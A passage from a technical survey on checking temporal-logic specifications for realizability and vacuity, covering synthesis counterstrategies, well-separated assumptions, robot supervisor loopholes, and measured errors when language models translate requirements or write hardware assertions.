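In such cases a *counterstrategy*, a strategy for the environment that defeats every system, is often more informative. Here it is "make a request and hold cancel on forever". An engineer can judge whether this could happen. If the cancel button is always released eventually, the specification lacks an assumption, but if the button can jam, the requirements really do conflict. Counterstrategies for larger specifications can be hard to follow. Some tools let the user play the system's part against the counterstrategy, but Ehlers and Raman call this a high-effort method because the user has to choose sensible outputs and keep track of every obligation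 each side has yet to meet. Maoz and Ringert's tools can instead compute a smaller, symbolic summary annotated with why the system loses.

### Verdicts from language models that a model checker confirms

Language models can now decide realizability too, if a model checker verifies their answers. *Natural Synthesis*, published in May 2026, describes a test of reasoning models on the 1,586 specifications of the 2025 synthesis competition. For each specification, the model had to return a circuit for either a system that meets the specification or an environment in which every system violates it. If the model checker rejected the circuit, the language model received the counterexample and tried again.

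| Solver | Specifications decided, of 1,586 |
|---|---|
| ltlsynt, winner of the 2025 competition | 1,297 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first answer | 1,193 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after two rounds of counterexamples | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5, first answer | 1,392 |
| GPT-5.5, after two rounds of counterexamples | 1,467 |

Of GPT-5.5's 1,392 correct first answers, 640 were systems and 752 were environments, so the method works for both realizable and unrealizable specifications. GPT-5.5's lead over ltlsynt was larger on 57 especially big specifications. ltlsynt decided 19 of these, while GPT-5.5 decided an average of 41 on its first answers.

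The amount of reasoning accounted for most of the difference in results. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 decided 123 of the 1,586. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-5 solved 229. That experiment used less reasoning and no counterexamples, and GPT-5 could answer only with a system, so it could not decide unrealizable specifications.

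An environment circuit can certify that a specification is unrealizable. It takes the specification's outputs and produces the specification's inputs. For S1 and S2, a circuit that holds both request and cancel on forever is enough. The model checker must show that every trace of this circuit violates the specification, whatever the values of grant. If a controller met S1 and S2, connecting it to this circuit would produce a trace that both satisfies and violates the specification, so no such controller exists. The argument works only if the environment sets the inputs at each step before it receives the outputs, as the order of moves requires.

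If the specification has assumptions, the environment must satisfy all of them and still make some guarantee fail. The model checker therefore tests systems and environments differently. For a system, it checks separately whether each guarantee holds on every trace that satisfies the assumptions. For an environment, it checks separately for each assumption whether every trace satisfies it while violating the guarantees.

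If the language model's circuit passes, the verdict is as reliable as the model checker, because the language model's own judgment is not used. If no circuit passes, the specification remains undecided, and the failure is not evidence that it is unrealizable. Some undecided cases may have had correct circuits that the model checker could not confirm within its ten-minute limit.

For the same 57 specifications, the researchers also tested whether the formulas that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from English were equivalent to the originals.

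| Result for the translation | Average per run, of 57 |
|---|---|
| Still broken syntax after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Proved equivalent to the original | 9.3 |
| Proved not equivalent | 8.7 |
| No result within 30 minutes | 26.3 |

Almost half of the translations that the tool could settle therefore differed in meaning from the original. Some of these may still be fair readings of an ambiguous description, and nobody knows how many of the 26.3 unsettled ones also differ. The researchers also observed that repairing the syntax could change the meaning, because the model's repairs then focused on getting the formula to parse.

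A specification is realizable if some circuit meets it. A realizability check would therefore not have flagged the eight translations per run whose circuits met the translation but not the original specification.

### Requirements for a robot that helps people dress

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, November 2026) gives an idea of what the alarms look like when people translate requirements carefully. It formalizes requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed, using NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Users of FRET write requirements in a restricted English with fixed fields for things such as condition and timing, and the tool generates the temporal formulas by rule.

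No language model took part. Two researchers wrote the requirements in restricted English, and two experts, one on the robot and one on FRET, checked every requirement. The work took ten weeks. The researchers started with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis and ended with 117 distinct formal ones, because they split some and merged others that expressed the same behaviour.

FRET's realizability check groups requirements that share signals and passes each group to a solver. The researchers ran the check separately on each of six categories.

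| Category | Distinct requirements | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | 42 | four groups unrealizable at the first step, two timeouts, one crash |
| Communication and decision support | 35 | two conflicts between requirements, and failures at the first step |
| Team capabilities and authority | 20 | three failures at the first step, several timeouts |
| Control and coordination | 10 | several failures at the first step |
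| Information sharing and awareness | 9 | no problem |
| Team performance monitoring | 1 | no problem |

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the failures at the first step to missing assumptions about the initial state. For example, suppose that grant must be off at step 0 and that every request must get a grant in the same step. If the environment makes a request at step 0, the system cannot meet both requirements. Designers may assume that no request arrives while the controller is starting up, but the check can use this assumption only if a formula states it.

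Both conflicts involved a requirement that the robot confirm a command immediately whenever there is ambiguity or risk. In one, this conflicted with a requirement that the robot use several ways of communicating before it confirms an incomplete speech command. In FRET's formulas, "before" means at a strictly earlier step, so if a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the first requirement demands immediate confirmation and the second forbids it. The other conflict was of the same kind but involved overpowering background noise instead of incomplete speech. The researchers proposed a revision and reran the check but do not report the outcome. The check also had to ignore the probability of more than 0.9 attached to two of the conflicting requirements, because FRET's realizability check cannot handle probabilities.

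Realizability checks raised alarms in four of the six categories, even though experts had reviewed every formula. A realizability alarm is therefore weaker evidence of a mistranslation than a consistency alarm. People seldom write down everything they assume about the environment, so a faithful translation of their text will often be unrealizable. Adding an assumption, weakening a guarantee or reclassifying an input as an output can each remove the alarm, whether or not the designers would want that change.

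Passing the check is not strong evidence of a correct translation either. Two source requirements for the dressing robot were that it listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback and that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. The translation turned both into the same formal requirement, which covered stopping but not listening. The check could not reveal this omission, because dropping a requirement cannot make a specification unrealizable.

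### Realizable for the wrong reason

A system does not have to meet its guarantees when the assumptions about its environment fail. This is reasonable when the environment violates the assumptions by itself, but it defeats the purpose of the specification when the assumptions could never have held or when the system makes them fail.

Contradictory assumptions are the simplest case. Suppose the designers also assume that cancel eventually stays off permanently, FG ¬cancel, but the translator drops the negation. The assumptions are then GF ¬cancel and FG cancel, and no trace satisfies both. Every controller therefore meets the specification, including one that grants while cancel is on. A consistency check on the assumptions alone detects the contradiction.

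A guarantee misfiled as an assumption is harder to notice. "Every request is eventually granted" omits who does the granting, so a translator could file S1 as an assumption. The specification becomes (S1 ∧ S3) → S2, and a controller that never grants anything meets it, even though the formulas are consistent and correct as sentences of logic. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives a shorter example, the assumption F out, where out is an output. The system can keep out off forever, which makes the assumption false and frees the system from every guarantee.

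Assumptions are *well-separated* if the system can never force the environment to break them. Maoz and Ringert, who developed a check for this property, report that specifications commonly lack it. Their check reuses the GR(1) solver:

1. Keep all the assumptions as they are.
2. Delete the initial and safety guarantees, and replace the liveness guarantees with GF false, which no trace can satisfy.
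3. Solve the game. Since the system cannot meet its guarantee, it can win only if some assumption fails.
4. Look for a winning state that the environment can reach while keeping to its initial and safety assumptions. If there is one, the assumptions are not well-separated.
5. Repeat the check on smaller sets of assumptions to find a small core that is responsible.

In the correct specification, S3 is the only assumption, and it concerns an input that the system cannot influence. The environment can always turn cancel off, so the system never wins the modified game and the check passes. If S1 is misfiled as an assumption, the system can win once the environment makes a request, because withholding the grant forever violates S1. The core then contains only S1, the misfiled formula.

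Ehlers and Raman used the same device, GF false, on an example with two robots. The main robot must travel back and forth between two corners of a room. The designers assume that if the robots are next to each other and the main robot does not move, the other eventually will. The specification is realizable, but the check finds positions in which the main robot can trap the other against the walls, which leaves the trapped robot unable to move and violates the assumption. After the designers weakened the assumption for the top row of the room, the specification was still realizable and no such positions remained.

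Two simpler tests from the same paper also catch the misfiled S1. The first removes each assumption in turn and reports those whose removal does not affect realizability. The specification (S1 ∧ S3) → S2 is realizable without either assumption, which should surprise an engineer who added S3 because S1 needed it. The second test fixes an output at a constant value. If the specification is still realizable with grant permanently off, it does not require the system ever to grant anything.

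### Strategies that abandon the goal

In one robotics case, solvers did exploit such a loophole. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, September 2026) describes a pipeline that produces supervisors for robots. A supervisor decides which action to start next, such as moving or placing an item, and the environment reports whether the action succeeded. The pipeline produces the GR(1) formulas by filling in templates from descriptions of the robot's abilities, again without a language model.

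In one simulated task, a robot has to fetch butter and bread and put them on the dining table. If every move may fail, the robot cannot guarantee delivery, so the designers need an assumption that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Let try be an output that starts a move and done an input that reports its success. A first attempt at the assumption is

GF(try → X done)

which has the same flaw as GF(request → grant): it holds whenever try is off infinitely often. The robot has to record each failure before it tries again, and try is off while it does so. The environment can therefore fail every single move without breaking the assumption, and the specification is unrealizable.

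The natural remedy is an output, pending, that comes on with an attempt and stays on until a move succeeds. The assumption becomes

GF(pending → X done)

and the specification is now realizable. But only an attempt can lead to success, and the robot decides whether to make one. If it gives up after a failed move, pending stays on, done never comes, and the assumption fails. The robot no longer has to finish the task. It must still obey its safety guarantees, because the solver uses a strict reading of the implication under which a broken liveness assumption excuses only the liveness guarantees.

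Conner and colleagues synthesized supervisors from this specification 44 times, with two ways of encoding the actions and 22 orders of declaring the signals. All 44 contained a cycle from which the robot could never reach the end of its task. Under one supervisor, the robot kept trying to place an item and never moved again. Neither the size of the solver's data structures nor the running time clearly indicated the problem. They also added a guarantee that the robot retry pending actions, but the solver returned the same strategy, because the robot didn't have to meet the new guarantee either once the assumption failed.

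The researchers recommend a formulation that makes no assumption about success. It requires the robot to either reach its goal or see an action fail, again and again. The robot is guaranteed to reach its goal only if failures eventually stop, but it cannot satisfy this requirement by giving up.

The well-separation check flagged the faulty delivery specifications, but it also flagged sound ones. One assumption for the delivery task was that the robot never carries two items at once. The robot's guarantees forbid it to pick up a second item, but the check deletes the guarantees, so the robot could break the assumption in the modified game. The researchers reworded the assumption to constrain the next step instead of the current one, which left the set of permitted traces unchanged. Five of the seven specifications they tested then passed, and the solver returned the same strategies as before.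 Only the two with the faulty assumption about success still failed.

An alarm also does not mean that a solver will exploit the loophole. A coffee machine specification with the same kind of assumption failed the well-separation check, but the resulting controller worked. Conner and colleagues therefore also inspect each synthesized strategy. Their program searches the strategy's graph for dead ends and for cycles with no path to the goal, and it blocks any supervisor that has either. This search requires specifying which signal marks the goal.

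## Vacuity: does every part of the formula matter?

A formula can hold for a design simply because the situation it describes never arises. For example, if a wiring fault keeps the request signal permanently off, the *trigger* of G(request → F grant) never occurs, and a model checker will prove the formula even for a controller that never grants anything. Such a formula holds *vacuously*, meaning it is true but some part of it, here the grant, doesn't affect whether it is true.

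Satisfiability and realizability checks would not reveal the problem, because the formula passes both and the fault is in the design. A translator can cause the same effect by choosing a trigger that can't occur. If one switch on a device selects either request or cancel, and the translator writes G((request ∧ cancel) → F grant), the formula will hold whatever the controller does.

### Replacing a part to see whether it matters

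In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa research laboratory published a method for detecting vacuous results automatically. In their experience, about 20% of formulas held trivially in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and the cause was always a real problem in the design, the formula or the description of the environment. The figure is a rule of thumb from IBM's projects, not a controlled measurement.

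Their algorithm handled only a restricted class of formulas. In 1999, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the idea to more expressive logics and examined each formula more closely, although Purandare and Somenzi remark in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that Kupferman and Vardi did not address whether this closer examination was practical or useful. Kupferman and Vardi replace a part of the formula and run the model checker again. If the design satisfies the formula whatever replaces that part, the part does not matter, and the design satisfies the formula vacuously.

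If the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, because a design that satisfies the formula with that replacement satisfies it with any other. In G(request → F grant), additional grants can only make the formula easier to satisfy, so the hardest replacement for grant is the constant false. Additional requests can only make it harder, so the hardest replacement for request is the constant true. In general, the hardest replacement is false for a part under an even number of negations and true for a part under an odd number, where being on the left of an implication counts as one negation.

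| Part | Replacement | Resulting formula | What a design that satisfies it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| grant | false | G ¬request | It never has a request |
| request | true | GF grant | It keeps granting, whether or not anyone asks |

The first row is the failed trigger. In the second row, requests may well occur and be granted, but the grants would have come anyway. This happens with the controller described earlier, which grants whenever cancel is off. If cancel is off infinitely often, the controller satisfies GF grant, and therefore S1, regardless of requests. A vacuity check would show that request does not affect whether S1 holds for this controller.

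The check needs at most one more run of the model checker for each part of the formula. A part that occurs several times is harder to test, because a value that makes the formula harder to satisfy in one place may make it easier to satisfy in another. For CTL, a logic that can also describe alternative futures, Kupferman and Vardi showed that testing such parts is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm always does it in polynomial time.

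They also showed how to find an *interesting witness*, a trace of the design on which the formula holds but all of its strengthened versions fail. For S1, one such trace is {request}; {grant}; ({}) forever, because a request occurs and the grants eventually stop. Neither row of the table applies to a design that can produce this trace.

### Vacuity without a design

For specifications that have no design yet, Fisman and colleagues defined *inherent vacuity*, which is a property of the formula alone.

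Let φ be a formula and ψ one of its subformulas. Write φ[ψ←x] for the result of putting a new signal x in place of ψ, and ∀x.φ[ψ←x] for the statement that this result holds however x behaves over time. Then φ is inherently vacuous if, for some ψ,

φ ≡ ∀x.φ[ψ←x]

In other words, replacing ψ with anything else does not change which traces the formula allows. Fisman and colleagues give the example G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant). At every step, either busy or ¬busy is true, so a grant must always follow, and the formula is equivalent to GF grant. The same holds with any x in place of busy.

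The signal x that replaces part of the formula must be free to change from step to step. For example, G cancel ∨ G ¬cancel requires cancel to be either always on or always off. Replacing cancel with either true or false gives a formula that every trace satisfies, so someone who tried only these two constants would conclude that cancel doesn't matter. But replacing it with an x that alternates between on and off makes the formula false.

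Another natural definition would call a formula inherently vacuous if every design that satisfies it does so vacuously. This sounds weaker, because different designs might make different parts irrelevant. Fisman and colleagues proved that the two definitions coincide. If one part of φ is irrelevant on all traces, it is irrelevant in every design that satisfies φ. For the other direction, suppose that every design satisfying φ does so vacuously, but that no single part is irrelevant everywhere. The argument then runs as follows:

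1. For each subformula ψ of φ, there is some design that satisfies φ and in which ψ matters.
2. Combine these designs into one that can start in any of their initial states. Its traces are all the traces of the separate designs, so it satisfies φ.
3. By assumption, it satisfies φ vacuously, so some subformula ψ is irrelevant in it.
4. That ψ must then be irrelevant in each of the separate designs, including the one chosen because ψ matters there. This is a contradiction.

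The proof works only if designs can have more than one trace. If a design has a single trace and satisfies grant ∨ cancel, at least one of the two signals is on at step 0, and the other doesn't affect whether the formula holds. Every such design therefore satisfies the formula vacuously, even though neither signal can be dropped from the formula.

### The test, worked by hand

The definition leads to a test that any satisfiability checker can run. One half of the equivalence always holds: if φ[ψ←x] is true for every behaviour of x, it is true in particular when x is on exactly where ψ is true, and φ[ψ←x] then has the same truth value as φ. It remains to check that every trace satisfying φ also satisfies φ[ψ←x] for every x. A counterexample would be a trace and a behaviour of x that together make φ true and φ[ψ←x] false. So φ is vacuous in ψ exactly when

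φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ←x]

is unsatisfiable. The quantifier has disappeared, because the solver treats x as one more signal and looks for a suitable behaviour of it.

Take φ = G(request → F grant) ∧ G ¬request and test whether grant matters.

1. Putting x in place of grant gives G(request → F x) ∧ G ¬request.
2. The test formula is φ ∧ ¬(G(request → F x) ∧ G ¬request).
3. Its first half, φ, requires request to be off at every step. G ¬request then holds, and so does G(request → F x), whatever x does, because its trigger never occurs.
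4. The part in brackets is therefore true and its negation false, so the test formula is unsatisfiable and φ is vacuous in grant.

To test request, we replace both of its occurrences with x, which gives G(x → F grant) ∧ G ¬x. The trace that repeats {} forever satisfies φ, but G ¬x fails if x is true at step 0. The test formula is satisfiable this time, so request matters. The formula restricts requests but not grants, which would be strange for a requirement about granting.

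S1 is not inherently vacuous. Grant matters because the trace {request, grant} followed by {} forever satisfies S1 but violates G(request → F x) if x is always off. Request matters because the trace {} forever satisfies S1 but violates G(x → F grant) if x is on at step 0. A design may still satisfy S1 vacuously, so the later check against a design is still needed.

Nobody is likely to write G ¬request next to a rule about requests, but a trigger can become impossible in less obvious ways:

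- G((request ∧ X request) → XX grant), two requests in a row bring a grant in the following step
- G(request → X ¬request), a request never lasts for two steps

Each rule is reasonable by itself and the two are consistent, but the second makes the first one's trigger impossible. Testing their conjunction shows that grant is irrelevant. The test also exposes the earlier pair, G(request → F grant) and G(request → G ¬grant), which together mean G ¬request, so grant is again irrelevant. Because the test checks each part of the formula, not only the triggers, it also finds cases such as the two rules about busy, where both triggers can occur.

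### Variants of the test

Replacing every occurrence of a part at once misses some cases. The formula grant ∨ (request U grant) is equivalent to request U grant, since a grant at the current step already satisfies the "until". Replacing only the first grant by false shows that it is unnecessary, but replacing both by x does not. Conversely, busy makes no difference in (¬busy ∧ ack) ∨ (busy ∧ ack), but only replacing both of its occurrences together shows this. A thorough tool would therefore run both checks.

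A part can also be replaced by the value that makes the formula easiest to satisfy, instead of hardest. This is pointless when checking a design, because a design that satisfies a formula also satisfies any weaker one. Without a design, it can show that a part adds no restriction. In the worked example, replacing all of G(request → F grant) with true leaves G ¬request, which is equivalent to the original formula, so the replaced rule is redundant. Replacing it with false would make the whole formula false and would not reveal the redundancy. The redundancy check described earlier is a special case of this variant.

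If the formulas are for synthesis, the check should compare the controllers they permit, not just the traces. Suppose grant is an output, cancel is an input, and the requirement is G(grant ∨ X cancel), which means grant must hold at every step unless a cancellation comes in the next one. The set of traces that satisfy this formula depends on cancel. But a controller must set grant before the next value of cancel arrives, so it can guarantee the requirement only by granting at every step. G grant permits exactly the same controllers, so cancel has no effect on synthesis. Like the realizability check, this version of the check requires information about which signals are inputs. Fisman and colleagues regard it as their main practical contribution, because realizability was the only sanity check then in use for such specifications.

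| Setting | Complexity of testing one given part | Basic check of the same complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Closed system (no separate inputs) | PSPACE-complete | Satisfiability |
| Open system (environment sets the inputs) | 2EXPTIME-complete | Realizability |

A tool can test the parts one at a time, so checking the whole formula stays within the same bounds, but the solver has to run many times instead of once. The paper leaves open whether deciding inherent vacuity for a whole formula in a closed system is PSPACE-hard.

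A more aggressive variant reports any strengthened version that is still realizable, even if it excludes more than the original. For example, it would derive G(request → F grant1) and G(request → F grant2) from G(request → F(grant1 ∨ grant2)). An engineer who sees these may realize that the requirement was for both grants and that the formula should have "and" instead of "or". But the variant also flags S1, because the stronger formula GF grant is realizable. It would flag many other ordinary conditional requirements for the same reason, so it is better suited to suggesting questions during drafting than to rejecting a translator's output. It can also require more computation, since replacing all occurrences of a part in a closed system requires exponential space.

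### Where vacuous formulas come from

Vacuity is common in specifications written by people. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a real hardware block with 50 formulas, in which 9 formulas in a set of 17 were redundant. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, also found that vacuities are common in benchmark specifications for synthesis. Their tool reduces the check to LTL satisfiability and returns a *vacuity core*, which helps locate the cause. Removing the vacuous elements could make synthesis considerably faster.

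One source is divided authorship. Suppose one engineer writes that a report eventually follows whenever the system is in manual mode, another writes the same for automatic mode, and a third states that the system is always in one of these modes:

G(manual → F report) ∧ G(automatic → F report) ∧ G(manual ∨ automatic)

Reports must then keep coming regardless of the mode, and GF report could replace the first two formulas. None of the three engineers made a mistake, but they may all have missed the consequence. A translator that handles each sentence separately can produce the same pattern.

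Logical slips can also cause vacuity. Fisman and colleagues imagine a novice writing G(error → (error U error)) for "if error is on, it stays on forever". Whenever error is on, the "until" is satisfied at once, so the formula is true of every trace, and a validity check would catch it too. A correct version is G(error → G error).

Their other example is neither valid nor contradictory. The requirement is that if no grant comes in the step after a request, none comes in the step after that. The faulty attempt is

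G ¬(request → X(¬grant → X grant))

The negation at the front makes the formula require a request at every step and forbid all grants from step 1 on. The last occurrence of grant is unnecessary, since the earlier one already rules out those grants. The check reports this occurrence, not the misplaced negation, so an engineer who only deleted the occurrence would have a shorter formula with the same wrong meaning. The check is useful here only if someone works out why the occurrence makes no difference and corrects the formula to G((request ∧ X ¬grant) → XX ¬grant).

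### Hardware assertions written by language models

The best measurements of vacuity in specifications written by language models come from chip design, where engineers state requirements as SystemVerilog Assertions. These are temporal properties, similar to LTL formulas, that tools can prove about a circuit. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) ran two published systems that write assertions with language models, SANGAM and AssertionForge, on two circuit designs and counted the vacuous assertions.

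| Design | System | Assertions generated | Vacuous | Share | Formal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i2c | SANGAM | 245 | 72 | 29.4% | 85.87% |
| i2c | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 | 22.7% | 73.42% |
| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 | 21.7% | 73.52% |
| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 | 33.5% | 70.33% |

Of the 905 assertions, 244 (27%) were vacuous. The 905 include every assertion the systems generated, whether or not the model checker proved it. Only an assertion that holds can hold vacuously, so the share among proved assertions must be at least 27% and may be much higher.

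Mali and Karfa attribute many of these cases to the model using a signal name that does not exist in the circuit, which it either took from the specification text or invented. If that signal is the trigger, the result depends on how the tool treats unknown names. Some tools reject them with an error. Others let the unconnected signal take any value, so the trigger can fire. If the tool keeps the signal off, the trigger never fires and the proof is vacuous. The paper does not report how many vacuous assertions came from missing names, so other causes, such as impossible combinations of real signals, could also be substantial.

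A four-bit adder shows how an incorrect assertion can hold vacuously. Of 20 assertions generated from its specification, four referred to a signal called tmp that the circuit lacked. One required, in effect, that either tmp is off or the lowest bit of the sum is the opposite of the correct value. The arithmetic is wrong, but the assertion holds if tmp is always off. Its label begins with "vacuous_wrong_sum", so the model may have been asked to produce an example of the problem, and the assertion should not be taken as a typical error.

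The example also shows why it helps to replace parts of a formula instead of looking only for triggers. The assertion uses "or" and contains no implication, so a tool that inspects the left-hand sides of implications would find nothing to test. Replacing the comparison with false leaves "tmp is off", which still holds, so the arithmetic does not affect whether the assertion holds.

Coverage scores, which engineers use to judge how thoroughly a set of assertions tests a circuit, did not reveal the vacuous assertions. *Stimuli coverage* measures how much of the circuit's behaviour the inputs exercise, *checker coverage* measures how much of the circuit the assertions bear on, and *formal coverage* combines the two. Across the four runs, stimuli coverage was between 86% and 93% and checker coverage between 65% and 92%. The set with the highest formal coverage, 85.87%, had 72 vacuous assertions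 out of 245.

Mali and Karfa conclude that the vacuous assertions were the main reason for the high scores, but they don't report coverage with those assertions removed, so their figures don't establish this. Stimuli coverage concerns the inputs and need not fall when an assertion is vacuous. The figures do support the weaker conclusion that coverage can be high even when a large share of the assertions are vacuous, so the coverage score and the share of vacuous assertions should be reported together, as the paper recommends.

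The paper also recommends giving the model a list of the circuit's real signal names and replacing any other name with the closest match before verification. The list is a sensible precaution, but automatic replacement is riskier because it can turn an assertion about a missing signal into one about the wrong signal. If a real signal replaced tmp, the vacuity alarm might disappear while the assertion still had the wrong meaning.

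### A language model as the judge of vacuity

Some systems try to remove vacuous properties before they reach a model checker. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) describes one for security properties of chips. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes properties from summaries of the design and its documentation, then labels some of them vacuous, and the system discards those. GPT-4o translates the rest into assertions, which a commercial model checker tests against the circuit.

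| Stage, across eight designs | Number |
|---|---|
| Properties generated | 450 |
| Judged relevant and correct in meaning | 377 |
| Kept as non-vacuous | 357 |
| Correct assertions | 348 |

The filter removed 20 of 377 properties, or about 5%, far below the shares that Mali and Karfa found. Fewer of these properties may have been vacuous, or the filter may have missed many that were. The paper doesn't report the model checker's own vacuity results for the kept and discarded properties, which would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

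The filter's prompt gives reason to doubt its results. It supplies nine theorems, most of them from Kupferman and Vardi's work, as "rules" for judging each property. Several of these state how much time or memory it takes to decide a question about vacuity, so a property cannot obey or break them. The prompt also contradicts the paper's main text. In the main text, a property that violates one of the nine is vacuous, but in the prompt, a property must fail at least one to be *non*-vacuous. A model following this prompt is not carrying out the replacement test.

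A filter that works from the text also lacks the information to judge whether a property is vacuous in a design. The paper's example of a discarded property requires a counter greater than 1 to go down by one in the next step. Ankireddy and colleagues call it potentially vacuous because its trigger never occurs if the counter is stuck at 0 or 1. But nothing in the property implies that the counter is stuck. The property is a meaningful requirement if the counter works. A stuck counter may be the kind of fault engineers are looking for, and discarding the property removes a clue to it.

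Testing for vacuity with formal tools would be more reliable than leaving the judgment to a language model. A satisfiability solver can test for inherent vacuity as soon as the formulas exist, and a model checker can test for vacuity in the design once the design exists. The language model could then help explain the warnings, as Mali and Karfa suggest.

### When vacuity is intended

A vacuous formula is sometimes what its writer wants, although Beer and colleagues found that trivial results always pointed to a real problem. For example, a heater might have the safety rule G(overheated → X shutdown) and also a limiter that prevents overheating. The trigger can then never occur, so the rule holds vacuously. The rule is still correct, and deleting it would be a mistake because a later version of the heater might have a weaker limiter.

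The other row of the earlier table can also describe a sound design. A controller that serves several users in fixed rotation grants each of them access repeatedly, whether or not they request it, so it satisfies "every request is eventually granted" vacuously. Rotation is still a good way to share a resource for many purposes.

This affects which extra requirements a tool should impose before a design exists. For G(request → F grant), Barnat and colleagues require that some behaviour of the system include a request and that in some behaviour the grants eventually stop. The second requirement would exclude the rotating controller, so a tool that adds such requirements automatically should let engineers switch off each one separately.

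Fisman and colleagues likewise do not think an alarm means the formula must be simplified. In the example with manual and automatic modes, engineers may want to keep separate rules because they plan to refine them differently or add a third mode later. The alarm is still useful because it shows them that the rules currently require reports to keep coming whatever the mode. For synthesis, Fisman and colleagues always prefer the simpler formula, because it leads to a smaller system in less time. Engineers can keep the original rules on file and give the synthesis tool the simplified version.

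Engineers look for the cause of a vacuity alarm before changing anything. Siemens, which sells verification tools, advises them to start with the trigger and correct any obvious mistake in it. If all the properties look right and some are still vacuous, the likely cause is a conflict among the constraints on the environment, which may together rule out the inputs that would fire the trigger. For assertions written by a language model, it makes sense to check the signal names against the design first.

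If the trigger and the constraints are both correct, the design may prevent the trigger from occurring, as with the heater. An engineer can test this explanation by disabling the limiter in the model and running the check again. The trigger can then occur, and the model checker has to verify that a shutdown follows.

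## Which translation errors the checks catch

A satisfiability solver catches formulas that contradict themselves, but these rarely appear in recent studies of translation errors. The typical wrong formula looks reasonable at first sight and is satisfiable, so the solver does not flag it.

### What recent models get wrong

Newcomb and Ochoa gave six language models 15 requirements from seven public requirements documents. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, which produced 450 formulas. The prompt contained two worked examples, and the models had to choose their own signals. The researchers judged every formula by hand and accepted any formula that was logically equivalent to a correct one.

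| Model | Formulas correct | Requirements translated correctly at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 14 of 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 13 of 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 14 of 15 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 14 of 15 |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 13 of 15 |

About a quarter of the formulas, roughly 115, were wrong. Newer models now lead, so the rate has probably fallen. The last column looks better than the middle one, but extra attempts only help if someone can pick out the correct formula.

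Two of the 15 requirements produced 47 of the wrong formulas. One of them allows a manual override except under two special conditions. A typical translation, with the signals renamed, was

G((automatic ∧ ¬condition1 ∧ ¬condition2) → X override)

where override means that the system permits the override. The formula requires the system to permit it in ordinary operation but never forbids it, so a system that always permits the override satisfies the formula. Taken alone, it is satisfiable, not valid, realizable and not vacuous. Only 5 of the 30 translations of this requirement were correct, and four of the six models never got it right.

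The other requirement was that only the user who started a call can talk and other users can only listen. Of 30 translations, 8 were correct, and many covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. All 30 translations were correct for a requirement the researchers had rated as hard, which was to repeat a failed connection attempt until one of several things happens. Its phrases correspond closely to "if" and "until", whereas LTL has no dedicated operators for permissions and exceptions.

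The researchers also noted what was wrong with each rejected formula, sometimes listing several faults for one formula.

| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| A signal has an unsuitable definition | 29 |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| An expected temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| The translation defines a signal and never uses it | 12 |
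| A signal has a negative definition, such as "connection unsuccessful" | 8 |
| The formula implies something that the requirement does not | 7 |
| An operator is misused | 6 |
| The syntax is wrong | 2 |

A parser would therefore have found almost none of the errors. Some of the listed faults don't affect the meaning. For example, a negative definition is poor style, but the formula may still allow exactly the right traces. Because Newcomb and Ochoa rejected every formula with any of these faults, the share of formulas with a wrong meaning is probably somewhat below a quarter.

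### Too loose or too strict

Older models did much worse. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 306 sentences from a benchmark of tricky cases and 141 from textbooks. The models received the signals in advance, and a model checker compared their formulas with reference translations. Averaged over all models and prompts, 24% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference.

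Only about half of the formulas parsed, so part of this failure came from syntax errors, which grammar constraints can now largely prevent. The paper does not make clear whether the 24% is a share of all formulas or only of those that parsed. If it is a share of all formulas, about half of those that parsed were correct.

In the best set-ups, the model had to write the formula as Python code, with a separate function for each operator. The paper's text reports over 61% equivalence for the strongest models with this method, and its summary of results lists a best figure of 72%.

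The main fault was in the scope of temporal operators, meaning how much of the formula each one covers. For example, a translator might write (G request) → F grant instead of G(request → F grant). The G then covers only request, so the formula means that if request is on at every step, at least one grant occurs. Models also sometimes swapped G and F.

The model checker tested for equivalence and for implication in each direction. If the reference implies the translation, the translation allows every trace the reference allows, so it is either equivalent or too loose. If the translation implies the reference, it is either equivalent or too strict.

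| Relation | Share of formulas |
|---|---|
| Reference implies translation | 34.45% |
| Translation implies reference | 31.51% |
| Both, so the two are equivalent | 24.37% |

Subtracting the equivalent formulas leaves about 10% that were too loose and 7% that were too strict, so the errors were more often too loose than too strict. Danso and colleagues instead take the difference between the first two figures as a sign of over-specification, which would normally mean that the formulas demand too much.

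That difference is small, but it was larger when the researchers tested Claude 4.5 on 56 sentences from the tricky benchmark. With no examples in the prompt, the reported percentages correspond to 54 formulas that the model checker could compare. Of these, 25 were equivalent to the reference, 14 were too loose, 4 were too strict, and 11 both allowed some wrong traces and excluded some right ones. On 56 security requirements, whether formulas were more often too loose or too strict depended on the prompt.

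Loosening a guarantee cannot make a consistent specification inconsistent or a realizable one unrealizable, so consistency and realizability checks cannot detect a translation that is merely too loose.

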